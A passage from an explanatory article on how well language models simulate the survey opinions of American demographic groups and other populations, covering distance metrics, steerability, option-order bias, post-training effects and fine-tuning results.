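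Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. A model that estimates exactly those percentages represents both groups perfectly, but guessing the majority answer for each person is right only 60% of the time. A model that predicts that everyone in the first group supports the policy and everyone in the second opposes it is also right 60% of the time, even though it badly misrepresents both groups. A test that scores only the best guess for each person gives both models the same score.

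Hu and Collier then checked how much of the available information models used. They gave models the profiles of 600 election survey respondents and had them answer 21 questions as those respondents. The profiles predicted people's answers to some questions much better than others. The more variance the profiles explained in people's answers, the more the models' predictions explained, and one of the best models explained 81% as much as a regression did. When the profiles explained less than 10%, however, the models' predictions often explained nothing. The regression is also a low standard, because it ignored interactions between characteristics. A label may therefore have little effect either because the group is divided or because the model misses a weak but real difference.

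### What post-training does to learning from examples

Examples in a prompt can do two different jobs. A few English sentences with French translations remind the model of a task it can already do. A few of a stranger's opinions tell it something it had no way of knowing. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call the ability to adjust to new information of this sort in-context steerability. They measured it on a collection of more than 90 tasks, many of which involve predicting one person's answers or ratings. The model reads a description of the task and then predicts each output, *y<sub>k</sub>*, from the description and the outputs before it. Its loss on that output is

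$$-\log p(y_k \mid \text{description}, y_0, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

The loss is lower when the model gives the actual answer a higher probability. On multiple-choice tasks, Sorensen and colleagues also recorded how often the model's top choice was correct.

Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In 76 comparisons, post-training significantly lowered accuracy 35 times and raised it only 7 times. On tests of general ability, where examples only show the model what to do, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so post-trained models can still learn a task from examples. They suspect several possible causes, including that post-training makes the models' default predictions too strong for a few examples to override.

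When predicting answers to the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries, the post-trained Gemma model was wrong about as often as the pretrained one but far more confident when it was. Given up to 21 of a respondent's other answers, the pretrained model was right 42.1% of the time and the post-trained model 40.4%. Their average losses were 1.50 and 4.10, which means the pretrained model typically gave the respondent's actual answer a 22% chance, while the post-trained model gave it less than 2%.

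Spectrum Tuning is an alternative form of post-training that trains a pretrained model on task descriptions followed by examples in random order. It adjusts the weights only to improve the model's predictions of the outputs. Before the first output, the model has only the description, so it predicts best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit, then updating as more examples appear.

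On data sources not used in its training, Spectrum Tuning mostly recovered the steerability that ordinary post-training loses. Accuracy was about the same as the pretrained model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in 3 and worse in 2, and the loss was lower in 14. When a question came without examples, pretrained models put only about half of their probability on the permitted answers, while the tuned models put over 90% on them. The tuned models' response distributions were closer to the target than the pretrained models' in 10 of 21 comparisons and further away in one. Sorensen and colleagues leave larger models to future work, so it isn't clear how much steerability today's leading assistants have lost.

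### Asking the model to reason first

Many models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tests whether this helps a model adopt a group's perspective. In one example, the model must answer as a liberal whether the government should give people in need more assistance, less, or about the same. It writes that, as a liberal, it considers assistance programmes crucial for people who are struggling, and then chooses "more". An answer counts as correct if it matches the one most liberals gave, so the test ignores disagreement within the group.

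Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of training two small models on OpinionQA. They fine-tuned some copies to give the answer directly and others to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4.1 Mini. They also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasoning and receives a reward only if the final answer is correct.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, % correct | Qwen2.5 7B, % correct |
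|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on request, no extra training | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini's reasoning | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 72.3 | 70.2 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best results for both models, and also on a second dataset of moral dilemmas. Reasoning alone doesn't explain this, since imitating another model's reasoning worked less well than learning to answer directly. The study didn't include an untrained model that answers without reasoning, so it doesn't show whether asking a model to reason makes it easier to steer. In Kinzinger's (2026) simulations of German survey respondents, turning on an explicit thinking mode improved the correlation between simulated and real answers, but not the share of answers that were correct.

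A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of whether it evaluates a policy from the group's perspective or just recalls what the group says, because its answer often doesn't follow from the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues showed the reasoning to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without naming the group, and had it work out which answer should follow. For the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning, Claude arrived at the same answer only 70% of the time, down from 79% before training. The trained model had often included opposing considerations, which obscured its position.

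## How a model's answers are compared with a group's answers

Pollsters get a group's response distribution by counting its members' answers, usually giving more weight to people underrepresented in the sample. Because a model has no members to count, researchers get its distribution in one of three ways, and the choice of method can affect the result more than the choice of model.

### Getting percentages out of a model

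The quickest method uses the model's probabilities for the option letters. Suppose that after a yes-or-no question the model gives "A" a probability of 0.3, "B" 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.6. The researcher discards the other tokens and rescales, which gives 75% for A and 25% for B. In sampling, which is slower, the model answers the question many times, either from one prompt or while playing many different personas, and the researcher counts the answers. The researcher can also ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option.

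Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tried these methods on a biased coin. They told models how likely the coin was to land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' probabilities for "H" and "T" were often far from the figure in the prompt. The models came much closer when they stated the percentages or wrote out a run of 30 flips.

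Meister and colleagues had five models estimate how groups such as Democrats, or people in a particular country, had answered survey questions. They measured the error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and actual shares for each option. This equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. GPT-4's error was 0.23 when it stated percentages, 0.28 when it wrote out 30 answers, and 0.55 when the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to the options. Giving every option the same share would have produced an error of 0.36.

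All five models were more accurate when they stated a group's distribution of answers as percentages than when they sampled individual answers, a difference Meister and colleagues call a knowledge-to-simulation gap. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since even 30 answers drawn from the real distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. On the American opinion questions and a set of questions about books, GPT-4's stated percentages had an error of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for crowd workers guessing the same percentages.

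Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a starker gap between describing and sampling in GPT-4o. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model described the distribution correctly but answered A in all 200 runs. They then had it answer 100 OpinionQA questions as 100 personas. They repeated some of the persona-question pairs 50 times each, and 57% of those pairs produced the same answer every time. A real person might be just as consistent, but each persona stands for many people. The personas' pooled answers had an error of 0.46 relative to the American public's, compared with 0.22 when the model was asked once for the public's percentages. Post-training seems to make sampling worse, as OLMo-2's errors on simple distributions grew at every stage of post-training.

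A model may contain accurate information about how a group answers and still give answers that don't match the group's. Giving the same answer 50 times doesn't mean the model represents the group as unanimous. Its estimates of what percentage of the group would choose each answer are better evidence of how it represents the group, though they could come from memorized polls.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

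The options in an opinion survey often form a scale, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all". Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is nearly right, and a model that always answers "not at all" is as wrong as it could be, but total variation gives both the worst possible score. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, where moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.1. For *N* options in order, the distance between distributions *P* and *Q* is

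$$W(P, Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left| F_P(k) - F_Q(k) \right|$$

where *F<sub>P</sub>(k)* is the share of *P* that falls on option *k* or an earlier one. The largest possible distance is *N* − 1, when everyone in *P* is at one end of the scale and everyone in *Q* is at the other. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the alignment score:

$$A(P, Q) = 1 - \frac{W(P, Q)}{N - 1}$$

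A perfect match scores 1, and answers at opposite extremes score 0. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* leaves out refusals, which don't fit on the scale, and places an option like "about the same" in the middle even though it is listed last.

Options with no natural order, such as types of health insurance, need a different measure. One choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{k} P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

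It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It also depends on which distribution comes first, and it is infinite if *Q* gives no probability to an option that *P* uses. If a model rules out an answer that a few people gave, the result can therefore be infinite or only moderate, depending on the direction of the comparison.

A simpler measure, modal-answer accuracy, is the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is also the group's most common one. It doesn't measure disagreement within the group.

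Comparing average answers would also hide disagreement. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) describes a comment about abortion laws that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. The two groups had the same average rating, but the men all chose the second or third point, while two women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive.

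### A worked example

Suppose a question has four options, numbered 1 to 4. Group A's answers are (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05), so half its members choose option 1. Group B's answers are (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). The running totals for the first three options are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 for A, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for B. The differences between these totals are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.35, which sum to 1.25, so the alignment between the groups is 1 − 1.25/3 ≈ 0.58.

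Suppose a model, asked to speak as a member of B, gives the answers (0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The table compares them with some alternatives.

| | Shares of options 1 to 4 | Mean | Variance | Alignment with B | Total variation from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Group A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Model speaking as B | 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
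| Average of A and B | 0.3, 0.25, 0.225, 0.225 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Equal shares | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

The model has a high alignment score, 0.80, and the same mean as group B. But its answers have only a fifth of the group's variance, and its most common answer is option 3, while the group's is option 4. By total variation, the model is as far from group B as group A is. The alignment score penalizes these differences less because most of the misplaced answers are only one option off.

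Models often predict a group's average answer well but vary too little in their answers. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on personality surveys and economic games. General-purpose models predicted the population's mean more accurately than models trained specifically on behavioural data, but they underestimated how much people differ.

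The average of A and B is a group-blind baseline, because it makes the same prediction whichever group the researcher names. It scores 0.79, almost as much as the model, so a high alignment score may have almost nothing to do with the group label. The model in the example did respond to the label, since its mean moved to the right place, but its score doesn't show this. Half of the baseline here comes from B itself because there are only two groups, whereas each of sixty equally weighted groups would contribute less than 2%.

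Even equal shares, which use no survey data at all, beat the model here. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, build this comparison into their score:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{total variation between model and people}}{\text{total variation between equal shares and people}}\right)$$

A perfect model scores 100, and one that does no better than giving every answer an equal share scores 0. In practice, they average the score's denominator over each dataset, because it would be zero on a question where people's answers were evenly split. They used the percentages that post-trained models wrote out and the probabilities that base models assigned to each option. Of the 45 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored highest at 40.8, and ten scored below zero. Equal shares are often easier to beat than a group-blind average, though, because they ignore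 whatever the groups have in common.

### What the group label adds

Steerability is how much closer a model's answers come to a group's once the prompt names the group:

$$\text{steerability} = A(\text{model with label}, \text{group}) - A(\text{model without label}, \text{group})$$

If the model in the example gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) when the prompt names no group, its default alignment with B is 0.70 and its steerability towards B is 0.10. Negative steerability means that naming the group moved the model's answers away from the group's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* uses "steerability" for the alignment score when the prompt names the group, 0.80 in this case, and takes the highest score from three prompts for each question. By that definition, a model can be highly steerable even if naming the group doesn't change its answers.

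The two prompts should differ only in the label. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) made such a comparison on World Values Survey questions and found that adding several demographic traits brought no consistent overall improvement. In the same study, random guessing scored 0.54 out of 1 on a measure that combines exact matches with closeness on the answer scale.

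Positive steerability doesn't prove that the model has learned the group's views. If its default answers all fall on one option, any prompt that makes them more varied will probably bring them closer to those of a divided group, even if the prompt names the wrong group. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore check their results against modal-answer accuracy, which doesn't rise just because a model's answers are more varied.

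A more direct test is to compare the differences between groups. The further apart two groups are in the survey, the more the model's answers for them should differ. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) divided World Values Survey respondents into 687 small groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They calculated the distance between every pair of groups in the survey, and again in the model's answers. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances is 1 if the model's answers rank all the pairs by distance in the same order as the survey, and about 0 if the model's differences between groups are unrelated to those in the survey.

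They tested several models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra, on four questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust, including versions fine-tuned on German or Mexican survey answers. The median alignment with the individual groups was about 0.83, but the median correlation was only about 0.06. Groups this small have noisy survey results, which probably lowers the correlation that even a perfect model could reach. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.83 would never suspect that the models had so little idea which groups differ from which. (Another test, which *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) proposes, is whether a group's answers to different questions correlate as they do in reality.)

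### The order of the options

A model's answer can also depend on how the options are ordered and labelled. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, without naming any group. The order and labels strongly affected the answers, and many models, especially small ones, favoured whichever option was labelled A.

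Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cancelled out this bias by presenting the options in many different orders and averaging the answers. Suppose a model picks A 70% of the time, regardless of which answer A labels. It answers "yes" 70% of the time when "yes" comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second, so its average is 50%. Base models behaved much like this. After averaging, they gave every option nearly the same share, even when the question was whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, which most people answer with "no". Post-trained models' answers were less even but still closer to equal shares than to the census. For GPT-4, the most accurate model, only 6 of the 25 answers were closer to the census than to equal shares.

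This can make a model seem to favour certain groups. In the worked example, equal shares have an alignment of 0.83 with group B but only 0.75 with group A, because B's answers are more evenly spread. A model that guesses at random would therefore seem to represent B better. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* reported that base models best matched people who were moderate, on low incomes, or Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in OpinionQA, these groups had the most evenly spread answers within their categories, while widowed people and those over 65, whom models matched poorly, had the least evenly spread.

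More recent tests suggest that the order of the options still matters a great deal for small models and less for large ones. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, reversing the scale moved the average answers of a model with 3.5 billion parameters by about a fifth of the scale's length. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four orders on models answering as personas and found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were sensitive to the order, while models with at least 70 billion were robust.

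Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested how paraphrasing instructions and reordering options affected the answers of four families of post-trained models. They counted how often versions of a question about opinions or values produced that question's most common answer. The average was 89% when they paraphrased the instructions and 33% when they reordered the options. The models may have been weak, since the paper doesn't report their sizes and reordering lowered the figure to 49% even on questions with a correct answer.

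Researchers can reduce these effects by randomising the order, which the software described in *QSTN* (2025) does automatically. Many psychological questionnaires also guard against a tendency to agree with everything. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured authoritarian attitudes with questionnaires in which agreement sometimes counts for authoritarianism and sometimes against it, so a model that tends to agree doesn't automatically get a high score.

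Jang and colleagues used this sensitivity by varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona description across GPT-4o personas. This made each persona's answers more varied and reduced the error in the pooled answers from 0.46 to 0.36. Across questions, the correlation between the simulated and real differences between Democrats and Republicans also rose from 0.57 to 0.68, so the added variety was not just noise. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words of the prompt left the answers almost as uniform as before.

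## Results for American demographic and political groups

The first extensive attempt to use a language model in place of American survey respondents relied on GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) argued that such a model contains many biases and that a suitable description of a person selects among them. They introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model match those in a range of human groups.

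Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for the model's answers. People should not be able to tell the answers from human ones, and should be able to infer a person's background from the answers the model gives on that person's behalf. The answers should follow naturally from the description in form, tone and content. The relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, but asked for repeated support across different data sources, measures and groups.

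### Word lists and votes from GPT-3

Argyle and colleagues first tested GPT-3 with a survey in which Americans had listed four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. They wrote a first-person backstory for each respondent and had GPT-3 complete the lists. Given the backstory of a young, upper-class, white strong Republican, it described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. The researchers then showed 7,675 human and GPT-3 lists to 2,873 people, who judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. They correctly identified the writer's politics (Republican, Democrat or independent) for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

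The second test used the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters. Each backstory gave up to ten facts about a respondent, such as race, age, church attendance, ideology and party identification. GPT-3 then completed a sentence beginning "In 2016, I voted for". The correlation in the table is tetrachoric, meaning it assumes that a continuous scale underlies each of two yes-or-no variables and estimates how closely those scales correlate.

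| Election | Republican share in the survey | Republican share from GPT-3 | Correlation | Votes matched, everyone | Votes matched, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it can't have memorised how people voted in 2020. But the backstories included the respondent's party, which made the task much easier. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans in all three elections, while for pure independents in 2020 it did little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict.

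In the third test, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 survey and predicted the twelfth. The researchers measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. The associations were on average only 0.026 weaker in GPT-3's answers than in the human ones. They concluded that researchers could confidently use GPT-3 to explore hypotheses about American politics before paying for human respondents.

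### Sixty groups and 1,498 questions

A year later, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, reported much less favourable results. They built OpinionQA from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships, and compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 demographic groups. When no group was named, the opinions of all 60 groups were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

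Santurkar and colleagues then steered the models towards 22 of the groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models moved modestly closer to the group they were speaking for. The improvement was usually about the same for every group, so a model that had matched some groups better than others still did. The gain may be an overestimate, because the steered score uses the best of three prompts for each question, while the default score uses a single prompt.

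All nine models were poor matches for people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues note that hardly any of the workers whose feedback OpenAI had used in post-training were over 65. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base models, which had received no such feedback, also did badly on these groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the answers of older and widowed people are spread unusually unevenly across the options. This may be another part of the explanation, since a model that guesses matches uneven answers poorly.

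### Why the two verdicts differ

The two studies gave models different tasks. Hu and Collier's regressions explained far more of the variation in votes than in people's ratings of texts, so a model that has learned who votes for whom may look excellent on elections but mediocre on most other subjects. Argyle and colleagues also described each person by several traits, including party and ideology, whereas an OpinionQA prompt names only one.

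The studies also scored the models differently. Argyle and colleagues counted any probability above 50% as a Republican vote, whether GPT-3 gave 51% or 99%, whereas the alignment score used with OpinionQA is lower when a model is too certain.

Whether a model is post-trained may also affect its accuracy. *Emulate or Estimate?* attributes much of the conflict in this literature to researchers testing post-trained models on a task that suits base models. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 Pew questions about economics, for the general public and six groups. When the models answered as individual respondents in free text, the base model in each pair came closer to the real response distributions in every comparison. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models, the average total variation from the real distributions was 0.27 for the base model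 and 0.43 for the post-trained one. The base models also reproduced the similarities between groups more accurately. The rank correlation between simulated and real distances between groups was 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained ones.

This fits the success of GPT-3, a base model, but it can't fully reconcile the two early studies, because four of the nine models in the OpinionQA comparison were base models, including GPT-3.

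The simulated Czech election shows that a model can predict votes well without being told a person's party. Neruda and colleagues left party and ideology out of their profiles, and their simulated vote shares for 2021 were off by about 2.5 percentage points per party. One profile describes a 43-year-old man from a village in the Beroun district who works full-time and is not very interested in politics. The researchers weighted each person's estimated party preferences by the estimated chance that the person voted.

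The national totals are weak evidence, because errors in opposite directions cancel out and some of the models had memorized the result. The relationships between parties are more informative. GPT-4o's predicted support for SPOLU and PirSTAN, two centrist and centre-right coalitions, was positively correlated (0.76), while its predicted support for PirSTAN and the populist party ANO was negatively correlated (−0.81). Real voters showed a similar pattern, with about 370,000 switching from PirSTAN to SPOLU late in the campaign and almost none moving between PirSTAN and ANO. But Neruda and colleagues consider elections an unusually easy case, and expect subjects with less online coverage, such as trust in institutions, to be harder.

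### The default perspective after post-training

OpinionQA also shows whose views a model expresses when the prompt doesn't name a group. The table gives the alignment of five ideological groups with two OpenAI models, davinci (the base version of GPT-3) and text-davinci-003 (a later, post-trained model).

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
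| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The post-trained model was further than the base model from every group, including liberals, but its distance from liberals grew less than its distance from the others. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards liberals, which is accurate in relative terms. The pattern was similar for income. The base model was closest to people earning under $30,000 (0.801), and the post-trained model was closest to those earning $100,000 or more, although its score for that group was lower than the base model's (0.708 compared with 0.777).

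All scores fell because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers resembled the most common opinion among liberals and moderates, as if nearly everyone in those groups held it. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. On religion, however, its answers were closest to those of conservatives. Later models also seem to lean left overall. Neruda and colleagues cite a comparison of 24 models in which most of the conversational ones gave left-of-centre answers.

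During post-training, developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores replies as a stand-in for human judgement. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven public reward models on OpinionQA by having them score each option *c* of a question *q* and converting the scores *r* into shares:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q, c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q, c')}}$$

The reward models agreed most with Southerners and people with less formal education, nearly the reverse of the pattern for text-davinci-003. Ranking the groups by agreement gave similar orders across the reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Using a reward model therefore doesn't by itself produce the default toward liberal, educated people's views that OpenAI's models had.

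Elle then named a group in the prompt, in the same three ways as the OpinionQA study. The effect sizes were all small (0.06, 0.09 and 0.15), and most reward models matched a group better when the prompt didn't mention it. Elle tested the models mostly in late 2024, and they were fairly weak by current standards. Their developers had also trained them to judge replies, not to play roles. Still, the results show that a network can learn to evaluate without learning to adjust its evaluation to a group. In the formula *f(x, g) = m(x) + d(x, g)*, these models have something like the common verdict *m* and almost no *d*.

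### Newer models

Hu and colleagues designed SimBench to replace this mix of different tests with a standard one. It combines 20 datasets, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas, economic games and personality tests, with participants from over 130 countries. In one part, models predict the answers of a dataset's whole population. The other part uses OpinionQA and four surveys from other parts of the world to test how well models predict the answers of specific groups.

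Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall score, 40.8 out of 100, but it did better at predicting American opinion, scoring 67.2 on OpinionQA when the target was the whole public. It scored below zero on ratings of jokes and on a personality test of Machiavellianism, meaning its predictions were worse than giving every answer an equal share.

Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, but only at 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. Larger models did better, while extra reasoning before answering made little difference. If the reports account is right, knowledge should matter more than reasoning. But the correlation could also arise if models evaluate policies from people's perspective, since knowing a lot about those people would help with that too.

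Models were slightly worse at predicting a specific group's answers than the whole population's answers to the same questions. The table gives the average change in score by type of group.

| Groups defined by | Change in SimBench score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
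| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups disagreed strongly, so they regard these figures as an upper bound on the difficulty. The small change for gender doesn't necessarily show skill, because a model can ignore the label and lose little accuracy if men and women answer much as the whole population does. Religious practice probably divides people more, so mistakes about it reduce accuracy more.

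*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a label helps a model predict a group's answers to American surveys. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the percentage of people choosing each option, first with no description, then with "You are from USA", and then with one attribute of the group, such as "You are Male". The table shows the total variation distance between the model's estimates and the group's real answers, averaged over many groups.

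| Survey | No description | Country only | One attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| OpinionQA, poll about guns | 0.189 | 0.173 | 0.178 |
| OpinionQA, poll about gender | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.130 |

On both OpinionQA polls, most of the improvement comes from mentioning the United States. Naming the group's attribute instead helps a little more on two of the surveys and slightly hurts on the one about guns. When Claude invented 30 detailed personas for each group, errors were higher than with the single attribute on all three surveys. As with SimBench, part of the reason may be that many of these groups differ little from the public.

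Asking for percentages remains the more accurate method for post-trained models. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, had an average total variation of 0.14 when it estimated the distributions directly, compared with 0.27 for a baseline that gives every answer an equal share. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini generally predicted the answers of their twenty groups better when asked for a group's distribution than when asked to simulate its members.

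Models have improved less at simulating individuals. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, predict people's answers to ten General Social Survey questions. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. At best, the models tied with the table, and they did worse than statistical predictors trained on the same data. A lookup table requires existing survey answers to the question, which a pollster piloting a new question doesn't have.

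Even the strongest recent models can fail at playing individuals. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), the answers of personas played by OpenAI's GPT-6-sol differed from human answers by 31 percentage points on seven survey questions. The failure also occurred with 256 American personas that the researchers checked against Pew polls.

A more lenient test is whether a model gets the direction of a difference between groups right. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o personas got the direction right for Democrats and Republicans on 64% of 25 questions, or 76% with varied prompts. For current models, the best figures come from Europe. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports 83% for Claude Opus 5 and 81% for Claude Opus 5.5, after each had seen some example answers, and 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. The test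 counts an unchanged answer as half right, so a model that gave the same answers for every group would score 50%. By this measure, current models clearly use the group label and do slightly better than a conventional statistical model.

Models have done less well on Argyle and colleagues' fourth criterion, that relationships between answers should match those in human data. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point in space and measured how far real people were from the nearest simulated person. They divided this by the distance from real people to their nearest real neighbour, so a second sample of real people would score about 1. On the 2024 election survey, six models scored between 1.28 and 1.37.

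A crude procedure that draws each answer independently from the group's real percentages scored 1.25. It produces people whose opinions are unrelated to one another, but they still covered the real electorate better than the models' simulated voters did, partly because the models did not have the real percentages. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' percentages to match the real ones, all six models did better than the procedure, scoring 1.18 to 1.23. A statistical method that also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions did better still, scoring 1.09.

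### Fine-tuning on survey results

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained base models on survey data instead of only prompting them. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 questions from Pew polls that OpinionQA doesn't use, and the response distributions of 22 groups. For each question and group, training reduces the KL divergence between the group's real distribution and the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options.

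Suh and colleagues tested the results on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' real answers.

| Model | OpinionQA, prompted | OpinionQA, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, prompted | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
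| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Guessing an equal share for every answer would give a distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, and before fine-tuning the smallest model did barely better than that. Resampling the real respondents gives about 0.03, which is roughly the lowest distance one can expect. Fine-tuning cut the error by 32 to 40% on OpinionQA and by 38 to 42% on the General Social Survey, so the gains carried over fully to a survey family that was not used in training.

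The improvements also extended to groups absent from the training data. Suh and colleagues calculated how far training closed the gap between the prompted model and resampled respondents. For Llama-2-7B, the average reduction was 46.7% for the 22 groups in the training data, 44.7% for age groups, all of them unseen in training, and 43.1% for a further set of unseen groups.

A model could show the same gains by learning only how Americans' answers are distributed overall. To check for this, Suh and colleagues compared the real answers of people at one level of education with the model's predictions for people at another. Real people's answers differ more as the gap in their education widens. The fine-tuned model's predictions followed a similar pattern, but the original model's didn't. Only two of the six education groups had been in the training data.

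Training on two groups changed the model's answers for four others in roughly the right way, which is evidence against a strict version of the separate-concepts account. It is less of a problem for the reports account. The original model's training text probably included information about the opinions of high-school graduates, and fine-tuning may have taught the model to turn that information into percentages. A quarter of the fine-tuning data produced 72 to 78% of the improvement on OpinionQA, which suggests that the original model already contained much of the information. The test was also fairly easy, because education levels form a scale and a model can place an unseen level between two it was trained on. Groups defined by several traits, such as young Catholic farmers, would be harder to interpolate, and Suh and colleagues leave them as an open question.

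## Results for countries and cultures

Representing the values of different countries is harder for language models than representing those of American demographic groups, because models have read far more about some countries than others and people in different countries answer surveys in different languages. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, compared the answers of one of the company's assistants with those of people around the world. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, with 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey.

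### Naming a country and translating the question

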